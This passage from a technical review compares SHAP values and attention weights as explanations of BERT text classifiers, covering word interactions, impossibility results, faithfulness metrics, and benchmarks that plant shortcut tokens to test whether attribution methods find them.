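A second classifier, without interactions, could add −4.5 to the log-odds for "not", 1.5 for "very" and 1.0 for "good" whenever the word is present. It would have the same SHAP values as the original classifier and the same output for the full text. But removing "good" from "not very good" would lower its log-odds by 1, whereas it raises the original classifier's by 1.

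Redundant words cause similar trouble. Three classifiers could give "superb" and "brilliant" a SHAP value of 1.5 each for different reasons:

| How the classifier treats the two words | Either word alone | Both words | Interaction | SHAP value of each | Fall when one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Needs only one of them | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 |
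| Needs both of them | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Deleting a word with a score of 1.5 lowers the classifier's output by 1.5 only if the classifier adds up a separate contribution from each word. Words in reviews are probably often redundant, because writers tend to repeat their verdict. The BERT classifiers that Chrysostomou and Aletras tested kept the same predicted label until an average of 59% of the words were removed.

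A negative interaction can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that the usual interaction scores don't distinguish these cases. If "superb" has an effect of 3, "hardly" has none, and "hardly superb" comes to 0, the interaction is −3. It is also −3 for two redundant words that each have an effect of 3 alone and a combined effect of 3. The cases differ in the words' separate effects, which are 3 and 3 for the redundant words but 0 and 3 for "hardly" and "superb".

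A word can matter even when its SHAP value is zero. Suppose "superb" alone adds 3 to the log-odds, "supposedly" alone adds nothing, and "supposedly superb" subtracts 3. SHAP then gives "supposedly" −3 and "superb" 0, although removing "superb" would raise the log-odds by 3. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give zero to relevant features and credit to irrelevant ones.

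Redundancy also matters when a developer retrains a classifier. If either of two words is enough to classify a text, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on "superb" and another may produce one that relies on "brilliant". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rank correlated features differently, no complete ranking can be both stable and faithful, because a single ranking can't match two models that disagree. This rules out a definitive list of the words that matter for a task, but not a faithful ranking for one particular classifier.

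### Averages instead of sums

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that BERT's architecture prevents it from working mainly by adding up the evidence from each word. The weights in an attention head sum to 1, so the head takes an average instead of the sum an additive model would take. Interactions between words would be only a minor problem if BERT were mostly additive.

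Their proof uses a text that repeats one word. If "perfect" adds 1.5 to the score in an additive model, two copies add 3.0 and three add 4.5. In an attention head, k copies of "perfect" have the same key, so each gets a weight of 1/k. Their value vectors are also identical, so their weighted average is the same vector for any k. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input however often the word occurs. The same argument applies to every head and every later layer, so the final output can't change either.

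The theorem holds for any maximum text length of two or more tokens. No choice of parameters makes the log-odds of every text up to that length equal to a constant plus one number per token, even if that number can depend on the token's position. The only exceptions are networks whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof assumes that the network has no position vectors and treats [CLS] as an ordinary token, so that the text can consist entirely of copies of one token. Neither assumption holds for BERT. With [CLS] and [SEP] present and equal weights on all tokens, the total weight on "perfect" rises from 1/3 with one copy to 1/2 with two and 3/5 with three. The head's output can then change with each added copy, though by less each time.

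Leemann and colleagues argue that position vectors don't help in practice. To add up words, the feed-forward part would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far more texts than a network of realistic size could handle. They estimate this limit but don't prove it, so their claim about real BERT models rests on experiments.

In one example, a four-layer BERT gave log-odds of 2.5 to both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". It gave −2.6 to "worst" and −2.5 to "worst worst". An additive model can match all four outputs if it gives the second word almost no weight. That additive model would give "worst perfect" −2.6, but BERT gave it 0.0.

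Leemann and colleagues also trained networks on artificial texts made from ten words, with labels drawn from an additive rule in which "perfect" was worth 1.5. An ordinary fully connected network learned the rule approximately, and KernelSHAP gave each "perfect" about 1.5 in texts that repeated the word. For BERT and GPT-2, KernelSHAP gave it more than 1.5 in short texts and less in long ones. We would expect this if the output hardly changes with repetition. For example, if the output is 2.5 above the base value and the text is five copies of the word, each copy gets 0.5. The SHAP values are accurate about the network here, but they do not reveal the rule behind the data.

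These repetition tests probably exaggerate the problem. The training texts had 15 words on average, and texts of one or two words almost never occurred. On texts like those in training, the best linear formula for a 12-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.45 in log-odds. The log-odds under the true rule have a variance of about 5.6, so if BERT's outputs vary about as much, the formula misses less than a tenth of the variation. A sum is an average multiplied by the number of words, so the two are hard to tell apart when texts have similar lengths.

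The theorem undermines the common practice of adding or subtracting SHAP word scores to predict what the classifier would do with an edited text. It doesn't make SHAP values invalid, because Shapley's formula works for any payoff, additive or not.

### SLALOM's two numbers

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token a value and an importance. Their model, SLALOM, combines them as an attention head would:

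log-odds = Σ weight(t) × value(t), summed over every token t

weight(t) = exp(importance of t) / Σ exp(importance of u), summed over every token u

A token's value is the log-odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines how much weight it gets relative to other tokens. In the four-layer example, SLALOM can give "perfect" a value of 2.5, "worst" a value of −2.6 and both the same importance. It then predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0. If the importance of "worst" were 1 higher, its weight would be 0.73 and the prediction would be −1.23. In an explanation of a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

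SLALOM handles redundancy well. If "superb" and "brilliant" both have a value of 3, any weighted average of them is also 3. It handles negation less well, because the average always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. If "not" alone gives −1 and "good" alone gives 4, no weights can produce −6 for "not good". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

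One test measured how well explanations predicted the change in output when up to ten random tokens were missing. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. However, this version of SLALOM was fitted to texts with up to five tokens missing, which closely resemble the test texts, whereas KernelSHAP gives great weight to texts with nearly everything masked. Part of SLALOM's gain over SHAP may therefore come from the choice of samples. In a test that used only the ranking of words, SLALOM and SHAP had the same average score, 0.032. With 5,000 samples each, SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per text and SHAP took 11.6. The BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers for real reviews had only two or six layers.

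### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, that the Shapley value is the wrong tool for measuring importance. They first consider datasets in which two features always agree. Counting the pair as one feature or two changes the other features' scores too, even though the model makes the same predictions on all real data. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers because only one listed a stand-in for a sensitive feature.

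Their derivation fills in absent features to fit the context, but interchangeable words cause the same problem with any masker. In "supposedly superb", the value of "supposedly" was −3. If the review also contains "brilliant", and two words of praise affect the classifier no more than one, "supposedly" gets −4 and "superb" and "brilliant" get 0.5 each. The value of "supposedly" changes even though the output is −3 for both texts and removing the word raises it by 6 in both.

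Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity condition, which game theorists have described as "mathematically convenient". The condition gives sensible results for a linear model, where a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average. But in a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, every feature gets the same score. If the features are 10, 1 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each gets about 0.67. This equal split is a reasonable measure of what each feature contributed, because setting any of them to its average of zero would make the output zero. It doesn't help in choosing which feature to change, since a small change to the 0.2 moves the output 50 times as much as the same change to the 10.

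Another objection draws on research into how people explain things. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they pick out a few relevant contrasts. SHAP compares the output with the base value, which for text may come from a row of mask tokens that no reader had in mind, and then averages over many more contrasts. Kumar and colleagues give the example of beetles that grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. But Shapley values also rank the temperature first for a beetle with both mutations, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the example supports the objection less than it seems to.

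According to Herren and Hahn, Chen et al. replied in 2020 that the general approach is sound and that users must work out which kind of Shapley value suits their problem. This answers the objections about base values and absent features reasonably well, but not the one about interactions, because every kind of Shapley value gives one number per feature. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation, and as a prompt for further investigation.

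### Questions that SHAP values cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, formalised such doubts in a theorem about attributions that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the base value, which is Shapley's efficiency condition. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP values meet both conditions.

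The theorem concerns whether increasing a feature of the given example would raise or lower the output, and whether changing the feature would affect the output at all. A loan applicant might ask the first question about income, and a hospital might ask the second about a watermark on an X-ray.

Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the example and any chosen score. This is possible because a complete and linear score also depends on the model's outputs at the baseline, which may be far from the example. They adjust the model there to produce the chosen score, without changing its behaviour near the example. So a feature can have a positive score even if increasing it lowers the output, or a score of zero even if the output reacts strongly to it.

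Guessing can detect 90% of sensitive models only by raising a false alarm for 90% of the insensitive ones. By the theorem, no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a better trade-off. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion the scores alone don't justify.

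This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than the constructed ones. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, none of them text. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

The theorem also requires features that vary continuously or take more than a few values. In a SHAP calculation for text, a word is only present or masked, so the theorem does not directly cover the effect of masking it. The two classifiers for "not very good" show that the problem also exists for masking, because they have the same scores but masking "good" has opposite effects on them. SHAP values are even less informative about replacing one word with another. For "This film was filmed in France", the default masker never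 runs the classifier with "Afghanistan" in place of "France", so the values can't be used to predict the effect of that change.

In a linear model, the scores still identify how the output depends on each feature, and gradients show the effect of very small changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. This can take a lot of compute when many continuous features vary together. In their example, detecting whether a model reacts to ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs. With text it often takes little, since one extra run shows whether the label stays the same when a given word is removed.

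If a word's exact SHAP value is not zero, the null-player condition implies that the word changed the output in at least one of the masked versions. A word with a value of zero may still have changed the output, as "superb" did.

### Scores for groups of words

The obvious remedy is to report interactions as well. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* describes SHAP interaction values, which divide a feature's Shapley value into its separate effect and its interactions with every other feature. A pair's score is the effect of adding both words minus the sum of their effects when added separately, averaged over every context the other words can form. For "not" and "good", the difference is −9 when "very" is masked and −6 when it is present, so the pair scores −7.5.

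Because this method stops at pairs, it has to put the three-word interaction somewhere. Other methods, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, place it differently.

| Group | Full list of interactions | SHAP interaction values | Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| very | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| good | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| not, very | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| not, good | −9 | −7.5 | −8 |
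| very, good | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| not, very, good | 3 | – | – |
| **Total** | **−2** | **−2** | **−2** |

Both methods show the negation as a large negative score for the pair "not" and "good". They also find an interaction between "not" and "very", although these two words don't interact when "good" is masked.

*shapiq* (2024) introduces a Python library that computes such scores. A tutorial in the library's documentation, *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, applies it to a DistilBERT classifier and the text "I really loved this amazing film". The text's sentiment score is 0.472 higher than when every word is masked. The word scores are 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved" and 0.137 for "really". These scores don't show whether the classifier treats "really" as praise in itself or as strengthening "loved", which pair scores are meant to show. The tutorial estimates the word scores and the pair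 scores from 50 runs each. Six words can be masked in only 64 ways, so 14 more runs would give exact values.

Interaction scores are much harder to compute for longer texts. Six words form 15 pairs, but 512 tokens form 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one earlier framework for computing several kinds of interaction score does not scale beyond about 20 features.

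*SPEX* (2025) describes a method that handles more than 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses coding theory, the study of how to recover a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to mask so that a limited number of runs can reveal the important groups. It outperformed other methods on sentiment and question-answering texts, but it can fail if many interactions matter, and it may still need too many runs for many uses. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits a set of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its explanations were about 20% more faithful than those with one score per feature. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also uses a stand-in model, to approximate Shapley interactions and a variant that gives every combination equal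 weight.

The same arithmetic applies to attention heads. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 have 4,096 combinations, so *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps only single heads and pairs. It reports negative interactions among groups of three, which suggests that the heads are partly redundant.

Another approach arranges the words in a tree and scores its branches. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, allow branches to join words that are not neighbours, unlike SHAP's default tree. Their example is "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", where "even" changes the role of "sorrow" although three words separate them. To save time, they replace the Shapley value with the leave-one-out value, which is the fall in output when a single word is missing. This value is zero for redundant words. Their method beat earlier ones in tests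 on BERT classifiers, but those tests removed the highest-ranked single words and so did not measure whether the groups were right.

BertViz shows attention weights between pairs of tokens, but these weights may be a poor guide to how the tokens interact. Eggen and colleagues compared attention weights with Shapley interaction values on a few selected sentences and found only weak and inconsistent correlations. The comparison was preliminary, but the result is plausible because an interaction also depends on the value vectors and the later layers.

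## Testing both tools where the answer is known

The true reasons for a BERT classifier's label are unknown, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They either remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes, or train a classifier to rely on words they have chosen and check whether the explanation ranks those words highly.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the removal test its usual form. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Agreement with those marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that need only the classifier:

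comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(selected words alone)

P is the probability of the label the classifier predicts for the full text. If an explanation selects the words that mattered, comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is close to zero.

If the base value is 0, the invented classifier gives "not very good" log-odds of −2, so the probability of "negative" is 0.88. The table shows the score an explanation would get for selecting a single word.

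| Word selected | P("negative") without it | Comprehensiveness | P("negative") with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| very | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| good | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The word "not" scores best on both measures and has the largest absolute SHAP value. An attention map that shaded "good" darkest would score badly on both measures.

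When words are redundant, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can conflict. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for log-odds of 3, an explanation that selects only "superb" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone gives the same probability as the full text. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because removing "superb" leaves "brilliant", which keeps the probability the same. Human annotators also often mark enough evidence to justify a label but not all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected more exhaustive highlights for some of the test texts.

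They do not claim that their scores are the best possible, and they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. Removal tests became standard anyway. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with ten attribution methods and two measures of faithfulness, both of which add or delete words in order of their attribution scores.

### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

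When an explanation selects one word, its comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out value, expressed as a probability. Ranking words by leave-one-out therefore guarantees the best possible score for the top word, provided the explainer and the test replace words in the same way. Because that score is guaranteed, it is not evidence that leave-one-out is a good explanation.

SHAP has a similar advantage over attention, because both SHAP and the test run the classifier on many masked versions of the text, while attention weights come from one run on the full text. If a classifier reacts oddly to mask tokens, both the SHAP values and the test results will reflect that, even though mask tokens never appear in the text it classifies in normal use.

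The advantage has limits. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each word on its own, so its rankings may be poor when the test removes half the text. Gradient methods, which delete nothing, have beaten deletion methods on deletion tests more than once.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether such scores are better for a text's real attribution than for a random ranking of the same words. They used BERT-style classifiers on four datasets and computed attributions with attention and several gradient methods, but not SHAP. The real attribution scored better in 39% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 35% on sufficiency. For plain attention, both figures were about 40%.

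Chance would give 50%, but that baseline is slightly too strict. Zhao and Aletras used versions of the scores that set any change in the wrong direction to zero, so some of the failures may be ties. Attention can also beat random rankings on average, as it did for Eggen and colleagues, if a minority of texts show large differences. Even so, a deletion score for a single text is poor evidence about the quality of that text's explanation.

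Zhao and Aletras proposed a softer test, which sets part of each token's vector to zero in proportion to the token's attribution. The share of correct comparisons rose to 53% for comprehensiveness and 46% for sufficiency. But the choice of score also changed which method looked best. DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods, had the highest share of correct comparisons on soft comprehensiveness and nearly the lowest on ordinary comprehensiveness.

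Huang and Chan (2026) show that the soft test has its own bias in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps three times as much of the text in the sufficiency test and removes three times as much in the comprehensiveness test, so it tends to do better on both. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that makes the averages equal. After this correction, no method dominated on sufficiency for the two language models they tested, Llama and Mistral.

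### A benchmark from 2020

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared Shapley values with gradients, LIME and leave-one-out, but not attention, on several criteria. They trained BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM on three datasets with human highlights: pairs of sentences for natural language inference (e-SNLI), long film reviews, and tweets. They made five copies of each network, with different random starting parameters.

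Their Shapley estimator adds words in random orders, so it is not the SHAP library's default for text. They tested three gradient methods: the plain gradient, a variant called guided backpropagation, and gradient × input. Only gradient × input appears in the table below. It multiplies each token's starting vector by the gradient, number by number, and reduces the 768 products to one score, which can be either their average or the length of the vector they form.

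The table gives the results for BERT. Human agreement is 1 if every highlighted word ranks above every other word. The deletion test masks from 0% to 100% of the words in order of importance. A lower result is better because it means that performance fell sooner.

| Method | Human agreement: e-SNLI, reviews, tweets | Deletion test: e-SNLI, reviews, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.30, 0.08, 0.57 | 56.1, 49.3, 56.5 |
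| Shapley sampling | 0.51, 0.17, 0.72 | 56.1, 65.8, 53.0 |
| LIME | 0.47, 0.13, 0.75 | 48.1, 59.0, 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54, 0.09, 0.71 | 55.2, 69.0, 52.2 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.62, 0.19, 0.77 | 37.1, 50.2, 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.36, 0.12, 0.62 | 57.0, 64.5, 55.5 |

Shapley sampling did no better than random on the deletion test for two of the three datasets, despite its advantage on that test. Both results may be unreliable. On e-SNLI, its result and standard deviation both match the random ones to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the film reviews, hardly any method beat random, and results varied a lot between the five copies.

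The result also conflicts with Eggen and colleagues' finding that SHAP rankings were much better than random ones on BERT. Sampling noise could explain part of the difference, because Shapley estimates for BERT are unstable unless the number of samples is large, and the film reviews averaged 835 tokens. Whatever the cause, a method based on Shapley values is not guaranteed to produce a useful ranking.

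The two gradient rows differ only in how they reduce 768 numbers to one, but taking the length was among the best methods and taking the average was among the worst. Positive and negative numbers cancel in an average but not in a length.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested how well the attributions predict the classifier's confidence. Shapley sampling did well. In a version of the e-SNLI test that gave more weight to uncertain predictions, its average error was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the gradient lengths and 0.28 for random scores. This good result is nearly automatic because Shapley values add up to the output minus the base value. Adding them to the base value therefore gives the confidence even if the individual words have the wrong shares.

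Another criterion was consistency. If two copies of a network have similar internal activations on a text, a faithful method should produce similar explanations for both. The test included untrained copies so that some pairs would be very different. No method was best in every case, though LIME did well on BERT.

The untrained copies also show that explanations can agree with people even when the model has learned nothing about the task and so has no reasoning for them to reflect. For an untrained LSTM on e-SNLI, the length of the plain gradient scored 0.41 for human agreement, well above the 0.30 for random scores.

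### Attention against SHAP in 2026

Firmawan and Darnoto compared the two tools directly on text classifiers in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (2026). They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) on IMDb reviews and on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. They averaged the last layer's attention weights from [CLS] over all heads, and computed SHAP values with the SHAP library's text masker.

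They replaced the one, three or five highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens in 200 texts from each dataset and recorded the average change in confidence. The table gives the changes, in per cent, from masking five tokens.

| Model | IMDb, SHAP | IMDb, attention | Hate speech, SHAP | Hate speech, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
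| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP won in every case, including with one and three tokens. It also beat plain attention in the masking tests of Eggen and colleagues, but there gradient-weighted attention did about as well as SHAP. Firmawan and Darnoto did not compare SHAP with a gradient method or a random ranking, and they masked words in the test much as SHAP does in its calculation. SHAP's advantage over plain attention may therefore be due more to the weakness of last-layer attention than to the strength of SHAP.

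The sizes of the changes are also surprising. Five tokens are about 2% of an average IMDb review, yet masking them changed BERT's confidence by 43%. Eggen and colleagues masked 10% to 50% of the tokens in SHAP's order and found an average fall of only 0.18 on the same dataset. Differences in training might explain some of this, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

A more basic problem with the hate speech results is that all four models were less accurate than a classifier that always answered "not hate speech" would be. Only 5.8% of the tweets count as hate speech, so that classifier would be right 94.2% of the time, while the models' accuracies ranged from 85.1% to 91.3%. An explanation can be faithful to a poor classifier, but these models are a weak basis for conclusions about working hate speech filters.

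Firmawan and Darnoto also report that SHAP is more consistent than attention across the two domains, scoring 0.61 against 0.44 for BERT on 50 neutral sentences. They define this measure as the correlation between SHAP's ranking and attention's ranking, but that would give one number per model, and they report one for each method. If they instead compared each method's rankings between the film classifier and the hate speech classifier, a higher correlation is not necessarily better, because the classifiers do different jobs and a faithful explanation should often differ between them.

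*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared SHAP, attention rollout and integrated gradients on a DistilBERT classifier for SST-2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. Kancharla found integrated gradients the most stable and intuitive of the three methods. Rollout often emphasised [CLS] and punctuation, and SHAP was noisy.

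This comparison is weak evidence. Kancharla judged the methods by looking at their output, and counted an explanation as faithful if the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction. That criterion is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The SHAP results came from KernelSHAP with reshaped inputs, not the library's default explainer for text, so the noise in them may come from that setup.

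Attention did better in a different kind of test. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attributions from a trained translation model into the attention mechanism of a new one, reasoning that better explanations should help the new model more. Attention maps were among the most helpful attributions for all three language pairs. GradientShap, which uses gradients to approximate SHAP values, gave smaller and less consistent gains.

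Translation suits attention better than sentiment classification does, because it involves matching words between two texts. The test also inserted the explanations into attention, so attention maps were already in the right form. It therefore probably favours attention, just as a deletion test favours methods based on deletion.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Testing on a classifier whose rule is known avoids much of this circularity. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding artificial words to the training data. Real data contains similar shortcuts. The paper cites work showing that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

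Bastings and colleagues used SST-2, IMDb and a dataset of toxic comments from Wikipedia. They copied some of the texts, inserted new tokens at random positions and set the label by a rule, whatever the text said. These altered copies made the training set 20% larger. They used three rules:

- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** those tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
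- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, they also put single tokens from the pair into ordinary texts without changing the labels. This stopped the classifier from treating any text with a strange token as a special case.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, BERT's accuracy averaged 99.9% and was never below 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

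The main score is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules. The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2, IMDb and toxicity, in that order.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
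| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| Gradient × input, summed | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.41, 0.44 |

The length of the gradient, one of the simplest methods available, found the planted tokens almost every time, though some researchers dismiss it because it has no sign. Averaging the gradient's components instead worked poorly, as averaging did for gradient × input in the 2020 benchmark. Bastings and colleagues say this is why another study that used averages found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

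The methods ranked differently on an LSTM, so a method that does well on one architecture may not do well on another. Gradient × input had perfect precision on the single-token rule, while gradient length scored only about 0.5 on most of the two-token tests.

Different failures can also produce the same precision of 0.5 on a two-token rule. A method may find one token every time but rank the other far down the list, so Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far a user must read to find both. For the ordered pair in toxic comments, a user would have to read to rank 72 on average with averaged gradients on BERT, but only to rank 2 with gradient length.

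The test is limited because all results come from one trained copy of each classifier, and the planted tokens did not exist in the original data. The rules also involve at most two tokens, while a real classifier may respond to sarcasm or to the tone of a whole paragraph.

### How SHAP would handle a planted pair

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP or attention. LIME is the method in the table most similar to SHAP, since both mask sets of words and KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear formula to the outputs. LIME found single tokens almost perfectly but often missed one token of a pair.

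Exact SHAP values can fail in the same way. Suppose a review contains "superb" and two planted tokens, A and B, that together mean "positive". When both are present, the classifier ignores the rest of the text and gives log-odds of 6. If either is missing, it classifies the review normally, and "superb" gives log-odds of 4.

| Tokens present | Log-odds above the base value |
|---|---|
| none, A alone, or B alone | 0 |
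| superb, with or without one of A and B | 4 |
| A and B, with or without "superb" | 6 |

SHAP gives "superb" a value of 2.67 and the planted tokens 1.67 each. The values correctly add up to 6. However, "superb" ranks first, even though replacing it with "dreadful" would not change the output. Its value comes from masked versions in which A or B is missing and the classifier falls back on the review's own words. The precision would be 0.5.

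Leave-one-out assigns 2 each to A and B and 0 to "superb", so it would find both planted tokens. SHAP would also succeed with the single-token rule. If one planted token gives log-odds of 6 by itself, SHAP assigns 4 to that token and 2 to "superb".

This may also explain some of LIME's errors, because removing half the words at random leaves a given pair intact in only about a quarter of the samples. The example shows that a SHAP plot can put the wrong word first even when the classifier follows a two-word rule perfectly and the calculation is exact. It can't be used to predict SHAP's precision in the full experiment, because real classifiers will not follow the rule so neatly.

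The choice of masker could add errors. For LIME on BERT, Bastings and colleagues usually got better precision with an unknown-word token than with the mask token, which is SHAP's default. With 3,000 samples, the largest difference was on SST-2 with the token-in-context rule, where precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. They suggest that fine-tuning included unknown-word tokens but not mask tokens.

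### SHAP on features inside a network

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP with direct interventions, applying both to a network's internal features instead of words. They used GPT-2 and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses an internal vector of GPT-2 as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features, and used SHAP to explain the probes.

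The researchers then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the score for "wonderful" as the next word changed relative to the score for "awful". If SHAP had identified what drives GPT-2's predictions, features with large SHAP values should have had large effects, and the signs of the SHAP values should have matched the signs of the effects.

| Explanation of the probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
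|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, probe with a hidden layer | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| The linear probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP tracked the size of the effects moderately and their direction hardly at all. Neither of its correlations with direction was statistically significant.

The failure on direction may come more from how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values than from SHAP itself. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the evaluated sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly noise. If the weight is 2 and the evaluated mean is 0.50, a background mean of 0.49 gives an average SHAP value of 0.02, while a background mean of 0.51 gives −0.02. The weight is positive in both cases, which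 would explain why the probe's weights predicted direction much better.

SHAP values for individual sentences did better than the averages, but they still correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect. Among features active in the sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe.

SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions changed GPT-2. For the linear probe, the SHAP values were exact. A weak correlation is therefore evidence that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, or that the choice between "wonderful" and "awful" is a poor measure of sentiment, at least as much as it is evidence of a fault in SHAP.

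The experiment also included edits with a known answer. In some sentence pairs, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. In others, they deleted the only sentiment word. SHAP ranked the features that the edit had changed above other features 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, where 50% is chance. The result for deletions is not surprising, because SHAP explained the edited sentence, which no longer contained the deleted word. Putting the word back and rerunning the classifier would show whether it mattered.

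### When two explanations disagree or agree

The methods in these tests often give different explanations of the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues show a film review, classified by BERT, that contains the name "eastwood". Gradient length gives this token the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked actors' names to a label could not tell from these scores whether it did.

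Part of this conflict may be only apparent. If the name counts strongly against the label, unsigned scores can rank it first while signed scores rank it last. Attention and SHAP also measure different things, so a difference between them does not prove that either is wrong. In a negative review analysed by Firmawan and Darnoto, SHAP emphasised "poorly written" and "unsatisfying", while attention emphasised "movie" and "was".

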